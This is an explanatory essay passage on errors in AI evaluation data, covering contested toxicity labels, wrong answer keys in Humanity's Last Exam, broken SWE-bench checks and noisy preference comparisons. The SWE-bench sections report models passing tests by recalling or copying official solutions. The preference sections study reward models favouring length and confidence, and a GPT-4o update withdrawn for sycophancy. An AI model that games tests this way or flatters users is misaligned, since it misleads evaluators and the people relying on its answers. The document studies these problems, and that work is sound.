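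Keeping every label preserves annotators' mistakes along with their insights, and the distribution of labels also depends on who took part. If many people on a panel scored high on the racist-beliefs scale, the panel's toxicity scores for anti-Black posts would be lower, and readers could not tell why from the scores alone. Collecting more information could help. Annotators can first review their own labels, as in VariErr, and a dataset can record who gave which label. Sap and colleagues recommend asking annotators a few questions about their attitudes for this purpose.

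But a moderator has to either remove a comment or leave it up, so somebody must turn the proportions into a decision. Another position is that they should do so openly. Suppose 30 of 100 raters call a comment toxic, including most of the raters from the group it mocks. A platform that follows the majority would leave it up, and a platform that gives priority to the people targeted would take it down. The labels don't determine which rule to use. Sap and colleagues ask whose perspective should count, note that the platforms usually decide this alone, and suggest alternatives such as juries of users.

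Stating a standard doesn't make it a good one. Whoever has the power to set it may simply write down their own preferences, and people may apply it inconsistently, as the German tweets suggest. Still, a stated standard gives critics something definite to argue with, and it makes it meaningful again to call a label an error, because a researcher can check the label against the rule.

For inference, where little depends on any one item, it seems better to keep the full distribution of labels for the minority of pairs on which people really disagree. For offence and safety, the case for an openly stated rule is stronger, because labels vary with annotators' politics and someone will act on the result. Majority voting is already such a rule. A developer who keeps the individual labels can publish the rule alongside them and change it later without paying anyone to label the comments again.

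## Exam questions and coding tasks with answers checked by experts

A well-posed physics problem has one correct answer, so if the answer key gives a different one, the key is wrong. This differs from judging whether a comment is offensive, where readers can disagree without anyone being mistaken. Developers compare chat models on thousands of questions with one correct answer. The best models now score above 90% on MMLU, a popular collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so researchers have asked specialists to write harder ones.

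The best-known result is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how a question got in:

1. A contributor wrote the question, a short answer or a set of options, and a worked solution.
2. Several leading models tried it. The question went forward only if all of them failed, or all but one if it was multiple choice.
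3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field commented, and the contributor revised the question.
4. The organisers and further reviewers chose the final set.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts at step 2, and about 13,000 questions got past the models. Reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates before the final selection, according to the version of the paper later published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

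The reviewers mainly judged whether a question suited the exam, and they didn't have to check its solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. So although an expert had written every answer, often nobody else had worked through the problem. The organisers knew this, and after the release they paid the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions.

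### Wrong keys near the top of the scale

A few wrong answers in an exam's key hardly matter when models fail half the questions, but they matter much more when models fail almost none. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions and a model's answers never match those errors, which is realistic for short answers, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%.

| Accuracy on questions with a correct key | Published score | Share of failures that fall on wrong keys |
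|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

For the best of these models, five out of six answers marked wrong are on questions where the answer key is wrong. A researcher who studies these answers to find the model's weaknesses will mostly be studying the exam writers' mistakes.

Wrong keys can also hide a model's real mistakes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 easy questions have wrong keys, and two models make 2 and 15 real mistakes on the rest. The second model makes more than seven times as many real mistakes, but if both are also marked wrong on the 30 miskeyed questions, the exam shows 32 failures for one and 45 for the other. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular tests to remove as many label errors and ambiguities as they could, and called the results "platinum"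 benchmarks. The leading models of the time still failed on some of them, including word problems for elementary-school pupils. With the old keys, such failures would have been easy to dismiss as noise.

Gema and colleagues also checked a subset of MMLU questions by hand in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), labelling each with the type of error it contained, if any. Where they could, they traced questions to their original sources to confirm the errors. They call the proportion of errors non-negligible, and found that repairing the questions automatically was hard even when the program was told the type of error.

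### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Step 2 of the HLE procedure selects questions with wrong answer keys as well as hard questions. The filtering used to build hard image tests from ImageNet has the same effect.

Suppose contributors write 10,000 questions, 300 of which (3%) have a wrong answer key, and the organisers keep only the questions that the model answers differently from the key.

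| Correctly keyed questions that the model solves | Questions kept | Share of kept questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,240 | 13% |
| 95% | 785 | 38% |
| 99% | 397 | 76% |

The contributors are equally careful in every row, so the share of wrong answer keys rises only because a better model leaves fewer sound questions in the exam. An exam built this way today would need much more checking than one built in 2024.

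HLE's numbers give a rough idea of the effect. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and all of these passed the model screening, about 2,100 (16%) of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers would have had a wrong key. The 3% is an assumption, and some attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question.

The filter also gives contributors misleading feedback. Someone who makes a mistake in the last line of a calculation sees several leading models disagree with the answer, and may conclude that the question is excellent. HLE offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper, which gave contributors some reason not to check further. Treating the models' answers as possible corrections would help. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of questions written at a workshop, many contributors revised their questions after seeing the models' replies, and sometimes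 changed the answers too. Several others found a mistake when they had to write out the solution. Contributors also rechecked all of their questions that no model had solved, which is where wrong answer keys should be most common.

### A wrong key worked through

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HLE. One observer sees four distant stars, with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° to both. The question asks for (1 − cos θ<sub>14</sub>) / (1 − cos θ<sub>34</sub>), where θ<sub>ij</sub> is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j. The answer key was −√2.

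Write q<sub>ij</sub> for 1 − cos θ<sub>ij</sub>. According to special relativity, going from one observer to the other multiplies q<sub>ij</sub> by one factor that belongs to star i and another that belongs to star j. The products q<sub>14</sub>·q<sub>23</sub> and q<sub>12</sub>·q<sub>34</sub> each involve all four stars once, so both change by the same amount, and their ratio is the same for both observers. For the first observer all the angles are equal and the ratio is 1. For the second observer it must therefore also be 1, which gives

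q<sub>14</sub> / q<sub>34</sub> = q<sub>12</sub> / q<sub>23</sub>.

Since cos 90° is 0, q<sub>12</sub> is 1, and since cos 135° is −√2/2, q<sub>23</sub> is 1 + √2/2. The answer is 1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

The printed answer, about −1.41, is impossible, as a quick check of its sign would have shown. A cosine is never more than 1, so neither 1 − cos θ<sub>14</sub> nor 1 − cos θ<sub>34</sub> can be negative, and neither can their ratio.

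There is no record of why nobody did, but the procedure shows how it could have happened. A model that answered 2 − √2 would not have matched the key, so the question would have passed the difficulty check. The physicist who reviewed it for the audit noted that the algebra in the original solution was right and only the final arithmetic was wrong. A reviewer with five minutes could have found the reasoning sound without recalculating the last line.

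### How much of Humanity's Last Exam is wrong

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. The audit combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading according to published literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

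Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper. Before release, they had run two audits of 300 questions each, in which experts checked the answers and the question writers could reply. After the first, they removed or revised questions with similar faults. From the second, they estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. They then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, as FutureHouse had proposed, and found disagreement on about 18%. Flagging every question on which at least one expert dissented, which they say is close to FutureHouse's approach, would have raised that figure to 25%.

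They argue that one expert isn't enough because, in several cases, another reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer. They also note that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, whose results a literature search wouldn't confirm. Both points are reasonable and probably explain part of the gap. But a question's author has a stake in defending it, so letting authors reply may also clear some wrong answers. Even 15.4% is far too high for an exam on which models' scores differ by a few points.

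In *HLE-Verified* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of sound questions could be higher than the 27% accepted unchanged, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, and "uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise to decide.

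Models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. All seven models in the results table also scored higher on these repaired questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. This would make sense if many of the questions had passed the original filter because their answer keys were wrong rather than because they were especially hard. The scores may also be higher because some new keys are the answers that models tend to give, since the team used models' answers to find suspect questions and sometimes to suggest repairs. Experts made the final decision each time, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

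The highest estimate comes from the study with the four stars, an audit of six physics tests led by researchers at Yale and published in September 2026. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 HLE physics questions without images. On 98 questions, none of its answers matched the answer key. Physics PhD students reviewed those 98 and attributed 86 of the mismatches to a faulty question or key, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model.

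So at least 43% of these physics questions were faulty by the reviewers' broad standard, which covered wrong answers, ambiguous wording and any missing assumption that a solver would need and couldn't infer. The reviewers also saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, which could have swayed them in the model's favour. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 questions, and for 13 of these one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third review settled such cases. Even if all 13 were the model's mistakes, and the other verdicts were right, at most 21 of the 98 failures would be the model's fault.

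After the faulty questions were removed, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on HLE physics rose from 47% to 79%. This overstates the improvement somewhat, because the audit covered only questions the model had failed. Any sound question that reviewers mistakenly removed therefore raised the score, and the audit could not catch cases where the model's answer matched a wrong answer key. The result for a test of condensed matter theory is more convincing, because experts checked all 50 questions, including those the model had solved. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the score rose from 61% to 87%.

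Some failures were correct answers that the grading program rejected. On PHYBench, another of the six tests, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the key was √6·P/18. The two are equal, but the program compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit. Across the four tests where the team examined only failures, 95 of the 250 failures were grading errors of this sort, 143 came from faulty questions or keys, and 12 were the model's mistakes.

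Grading may also explain most of a large jump in GPT-5.6-Sol's score on CritPt, a set of research-level problems. The model's official score was 32% on 70 problems, but it scored 83% on the 56 that the Yale team could review, with the questions' original wording. The official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own, with one reviewer per problem. Reviewers could use AI tools, and anyone who relied on a tool that makes the same mistakes as the model would have marked those mistakes as correct.

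### Language models as error detectors

Several teams now let language models choose which answer keys to recheck. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works on four datasets. The labels record whether a text is consistent with its source, for instance whether a summary is faithful to the article. That is a simpler judgement than whether an exam answer is correct, but the method also applies to exam answers.

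Four language models, each given four differently worded instructions, labelled 160 items from each dataset, and the researchers averaged the models' probabilities. When the average favoured a different label from the original, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either label and discussed any disagreement.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
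| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Overall, the label was wrong in slightly under half of the disagreements, similar to the share in the model-assisted search for errors in image and text datasets. That share rose to more than two thirds when the models' confidence exceeded 95%, which is still too low to justify changing a test's answer key without a human check.

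Training labels can be corrected less carefully than test labels, because a few wrong changes do little harm in training if most are right, while every wrong change to a test penalises a correct answer. When Nahum and colleagues removed or flipped the suspect training labels without having anyone check them, the models they trained improved by up to 4%.

The figures in the last column of the table are probably too low, because the experts checked only the disagreements between annotators and models, so they missed any mistakes the two shared. Exams like HLE have the same problem. An audit of the questions that models fail will find most of the wrong answer keys that cause correct answers to be marked wrong, but not those that cause wrong answers to be marked correct.

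### SWE-bench Verified

For coding tasks, the answer key is a set of tests run on the model's code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report or request and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the project's developers wrote and the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and the other checks that everything else still works.

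The scoring involves no human opinion, but the developers wrote the checks to test one particular fix, not to grade other people's. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task where the bug report says that a setting called "copy" has no effect. To pass, a solution must produce the exact wording of a warning that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

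OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 coding tasks for fairness. The developers first had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the report was too vague and on whether the checks would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either criterion. Phan and colleagues objected to using a single dissenter's judgment to estimate how many answers are wrong, but the rule makes sense for building a test, because discarding a good task does little harm.

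The developers flagged 38% of the reports and 61% of the checks. OpenAI discarded 68% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest for a new version of the test, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original test to 33% on the new one. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed many impossible ones.

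It hadn't removed them all. By early 2026 the best score had stalled at about 81%, and OpenAI took another look. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team confirmed any problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

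- **Checks that are too narrow (35.5%).** One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The checks import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.
- **Checks that are too wide (18.8%).** The developers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems at once. The report describes one of them, and the checks test all three.
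- **Other faults (5.1%).**

A strong model struggled with these 138 tasks, so the 59.4% is weak evidence about the other 362. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%, barely above the record at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been close to impossible. In one, the checks require a setting named "edit_only" that the report doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the project's release notes. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions from memory. A model can thus score higher because it has seen the answers, and the unfair checks make this worse by rewarding details that only someone who had seen the original fix would know.

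OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI sells models and has an interest in blaming the test for their failures, but its audit is easier to believe because the finding about memory also counts against its own published scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the test "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and retracted the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 of the test's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken (27% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and judged 249 to be broken (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

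The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some broken tasks have checks so lax that they accept an incomplete fix. A model could pass others by guessing what the developers wanted, or by finding the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Faults in a coding test can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

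Screening by people helped, but it is hard to imagine every valid solution that a set of tests would reject. The 2024 screeners also had to learn unfamiliar projects as they worked. Reviewers of SWE-Bench Pro could consult models' failed attempts, some of which were valid solutions. Supplying such attempts may be the main way better models make tests easier to repair, though better models also make each remaining fault more damaging.

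### Answers that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked without an answer key. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write proofs so precisely that a small program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the assumptions, no matter who wrote it. Nobody has to know the proof in advance, and two very different correct proofs both pass, which avoids the problem with the rope tension question.

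People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean's rules sometimes differ from ordinary usage. Lean's natural numbers start at zero and include no negatives, so it defines 2 − 5 as 0. The statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is true in ordinary arithmetic, but for these numbers it is false when a is 2 and b is 5, so no model can prove it.

The opposite mistake makes a problem too easy. If the assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring a prime number that is divisible by 4, any statement follows from them. A model can prove the "theorem" in a line or two, and Lean will correctly accept the proof, even though it doesn't answer the question the author had in mind.

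Lean's checker can't detect either mistake by itself, just as running SWE-bench's checks doesn't reveal that they test for the wrong thing. A collection of formal problems that no model has solved will accumulate false statements, as HLE accumulated wrong answer keys. But a model, unlike an exam candidate, can try to prove the opposite of a statement that appears false. If Lean accepts that proof, it establishes that the original statement was wrong without relying on expert opinion. Statements that are true but don't mean what was intended are harder to catch, because someone who understands the original question still has to read them.

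## Preference comparisons used to train and rank chat models

Developers rely on preference comparisons because programs can't check many of a chat model's answers the way they can check a mathematical proof. Public websites use the same kind of comparison to rank chat models.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Training on preferences has four steps:

1. A chat model writes two or more answers to each of many thousands of prompts.
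2. Annotators read answers to the same prompt side by side and pick the better one.
3. Developers train the reward model, usually a language model altered so that it gives each answer a single number, the reward.
4. The chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original chat model, because the reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

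The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the gaps matter, since adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction.

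The formula uses the level of disagreement to estimate how much better one response is than the other. If 55% of people choose A, it gives A a slightly higher score than B, whether the other 45% preferred B, misread A or clicked the wrong button.

### What errors do to the reward

Suppose 80% of careful judges would prefer A, but each recorded choice has a 20% chance of being flipped by a slip or a lapse of attention. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the comparisons, and the estimated reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The same flip rate affects other pairs like this:

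| Careful judges who prefer A | Recorded wins for A | True reward gap | Estimated reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 100% | 80% | no limit | 1.39 |

A still comes out ahead in every row. Random flips preserve the order of two answers as long as they affect fewer than half of the choices, though at this flip rate developers need roughly three times as many comparisons to establish that order. Large gaps shrink the most. The estimated gap between two answers compared directly can't exceed 1.39, so an answer that every careful judge would reject looks only moderately worse than a good one.

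A bias that annotators share causes a different kind of error from random flips. Suppose annotators make no slips, but they like long answers, which doubles the odds that they choose the longer one. If A is the shorter answer, its odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and it wins 67% of the time. Random flips give almost the same figure, so we couldn't tell from this pair's win rate which kind of error produced it.

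For a more closely matched pair, the preference for longer answers reverses the ranking. If 60% of judges would prefer the shorter answer on its content, but length doubles the odds of choosing the longer one, the shorter answer gets 43% of the votes. After 100 comparisons, its measured share could plausibly be from 33% to 53%, so a sensible developer would reserve judgement. After 10,000, the range narrows to 42% to 44%, and the developer would confidently conclude that the longer answer is better, even though most judges would prefer the shorter one on content.

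The reward model also applies what it learns to new prompts. If longer answers win more often than their content justifies, it will learn to reward length itself, here by about 0.69. A chat model in training can get this extra reward on nearly every prompt by writing more, which is much easier than being right more often.

### How often two people choose the same answer

Two people who compare the same pair of answers typically agree about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured agreement on summaries. Its *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, measured agreement on answers to general requests. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) measured agreement between its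 crowdworkers and its researchers.

Two recent studies test whether preference comparisons change much when experts make them or when people repeat them. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare work in their own field, such as legal memos and sales forecasts, made by AI models and by other professionals. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days.

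| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020: annotators with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022: annotators who supplied the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022: annotators who supplied none of it | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022: researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| GDPval, 2025: professionals with each other | 70.8% |
| Memory-aware study, 2026: the same person three days later | 68.0% |

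GDPval's professionals spent more than an hour on each comparison but agreed no more often than the crowdworkers of 2020. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Patwardhan and colleagues count a tie against a win as half an agreement and the work was far more complex. Agreement was also higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. As models improve, annotators increasingly have to choose between two good answers, so maintaining the current level of agreement may require better annotators.

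The repeat test is small, and chance alone could move its result by about ten percentage points either way, but it suggests that the 20% flip rate in the worked example is realistic. Someone with a settled preference whose choice has a 20% chance of being flipped each time would give the same answer twice in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). People repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to test models.

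Scores for single answers can be even less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched an existing dataset for cases where one person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 points one time and 54 another.

Taking a majority vote helps, but the measured gain is small. In the 2020 summary study, the vote of three annotators matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, up from 72% for one annotator. The labels may have improved by much more than these five points, because the researchers also sometimes pick the less favoured summary, which lowers the measured agreement. Suppose each person, researchers included, independently has an 83% chance of picking the summary that most people favour. Two people then agree 72% of the time. The vote of three picks the favoured summary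 92% of the time, but it matches a single researcher only 78% of the time.

The 2020 researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% after discussing them. As with the eye specialists, discussion may have let one person point out a flaw that others had missed, but it may also have let the more persuasive person win.

How annotators read seems to give some indication of which labels to doubt. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded people's reading as they compared answers. Those who reread the text were more likely to agree with other annotators, while those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree. The study didn't assign people to read in a particular way, so telling annotators to reread might not help. But a developer could ask another person to label the comparisons where an annotator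 went back and forth a lot.

### Confident answers and unnoticed mistakes

Low agreement would be a modest problem if the errors were random. The evidence on factual mistakes suggests that many are not.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined how different errors affect a general quality rating. One group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of text the user had supplied lowered it much less.

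The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, and had new crowdworkers look for errors. The researchers also checked up to about 60 answers for each tone themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
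|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers judged confident answers wrong about twice as often as cautious ones, but crowdworkers found errors in the confident answers less than a third as often. The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. Cautious answers may have been more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

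Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased, and with so few answers per tone the exact rates are rough. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that to explain. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn that a confident tone is a sign of quality. In the same data, ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68.

Annotators' general impression of an answer also affects how they rate specific qualities, so asking about accuracy and style separately doesn't guarantee separate judgements. The researchers sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, but crowdworkers still marked these irrelevant answers as less factual.

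In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found a similar pattern using answers they had deliberately made worse in different ways. Evaluators, including experts, rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A wrong date is harder to notice than a grammatical mistake because somebody has to check it.

Training a chat model to win approval can raise approval more than it raises correctness. Changing the order of the questions raters answer is an easy, partial remedy. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people who first went through the list of errors gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely.

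### Time limits and instructions

Raters often say they don't have enough time to check facts. Contractors who worked on Google's chatbot Bard told Bloomberg in 2023 that the instructions were convoluted and that they had as little as three minutes to audit some answers. In 2025, people who rated answers for its successor, Gemini, told The Guardian that the time allowed for some tasks had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and that they sometimes had to judge subjects they didn't know. These accounts come from workers with grievances, and they don't show how many labels were wrong as a result. But three minutes is probably too little time to verify a page of medical or legal claims.

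Academic studies can be just as hurried. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts with Google or Wikipedia and paid them 60 pence for each pair of answers. They report median pay of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking both answers for every kind of error. The researchers didn't impose that limit, but paying by the item rewards speed. By contrast, GDPval's professionals took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task.

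Instructions also affect what raters' preferences measure. The crowdworkers who rated overall quality for Hosking and colleagues could use whatever criteria they thought important. In 2022, Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. It credits this instruction for some of its models' improvement in honesty. Anthropic also chose its best workers mainly by how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations with the AI were, conjecturing that such people would also judge answers well. The research on passport officers suggests testing workers' judgment directly.

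### Agreeing with the user

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking. Models trained on their choices can learn to endorse a user's mistaken claims or praise weak work, which researchers call sycophancy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) estimated how well 23 features, such as how truthful or authoritative an answer was, predicted people's choices between pairs of answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. A model trained on such data could therefore learn to give up some truth for agreement where the two conflict.

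Agreeing with the user isn't always a fault, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separated cases by whether the user's claim was sound. An AI judge, which had matched human labels on about 92% of test items, scored how much each answer agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

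| Dataset | All comparisons | Correct factual claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it is harmless because it concerns true claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that models flatter because annotators like flattery. Meta trains chat models on human feedback and has some interest in that conclusion, but its table also contains the strongest evidence against it. When a Chatbot Arena prompt contained a wrong moral or interpersonal claim, voters clearly favoured answers that agreed with it. These voters wrote their own prompts, so the claims were presumably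 often their own.

Excluding ties, the preferred answer in Anthropic's data was the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Even a preference this small can matter in training because, as with length, a chat model can be rewarded slightly for agreeing on each of many prompts.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become markedly more flattering. According to the company's account, published that May, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with users looked good, and OpenAI released the update. More ratings from the same users would not have prevented the problem, because the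 trial measured roughly the same thing as the faulty reward.

### Public voting leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is the best-known public ranking of chat models. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote.

The ranking also uses the Bradley–Terry model, but it assigns a strength to each chat model instead of a reward to each answer. The site multiplies these strengths to give familiar-looking scores. *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same scale, explains that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

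The ranking measures what visitors like, and that includes presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the formula:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + *c* × (difference in style).

For length, the difference in style is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 units therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 units, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The fit estimates *c* and the strengths together, so a model that wins partly by writing longer answers loses that part of its score. The formula also includes headings, lists and bold text, but length mattered most.

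With this correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in the ranking. Arena has shown the corrected ranking by default since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tests a further correction for emoji and emotional tone.

It is less clear that the corrected ranking is better. Longer answers may win because they are more complete, in which case the correction removes a real difference in quality. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Longer answers and those with more bold text or more varied vocabulary won more often, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote them.

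Correcting for all the measured style features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Turning on the simpler correction on the site's own leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues then compared the rankings with Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which doesn't use votes. For the 38 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.72 before any correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after correcting for everything. The small drop after correcting for formatting could be chance, but there is no sign that the correction improved the match. The comparison left out GPT-5.3 and that version of Mistral Medium, so it doesn't show whether those large moves were right. The paper recommends publishing both rankings, which seems sensible until someone runs an experiment that changes only the formatting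 of an answer. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. When people voted after one exchange, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% higher odds when they voted after several exchanges. People may learn to look past formatting as they read more, though those who continue a conversation probably differ from those who don't.

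### Verdicts that drift and rankings that hold

Leaderboards also provide some of the best evidence for comparing answers instead of scoring them one at a time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change in that time.

In fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation. The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompt's language, type and difficulty, so harder prompts don't fully explain it either. The most likely reason is that better models had raised people's standards.

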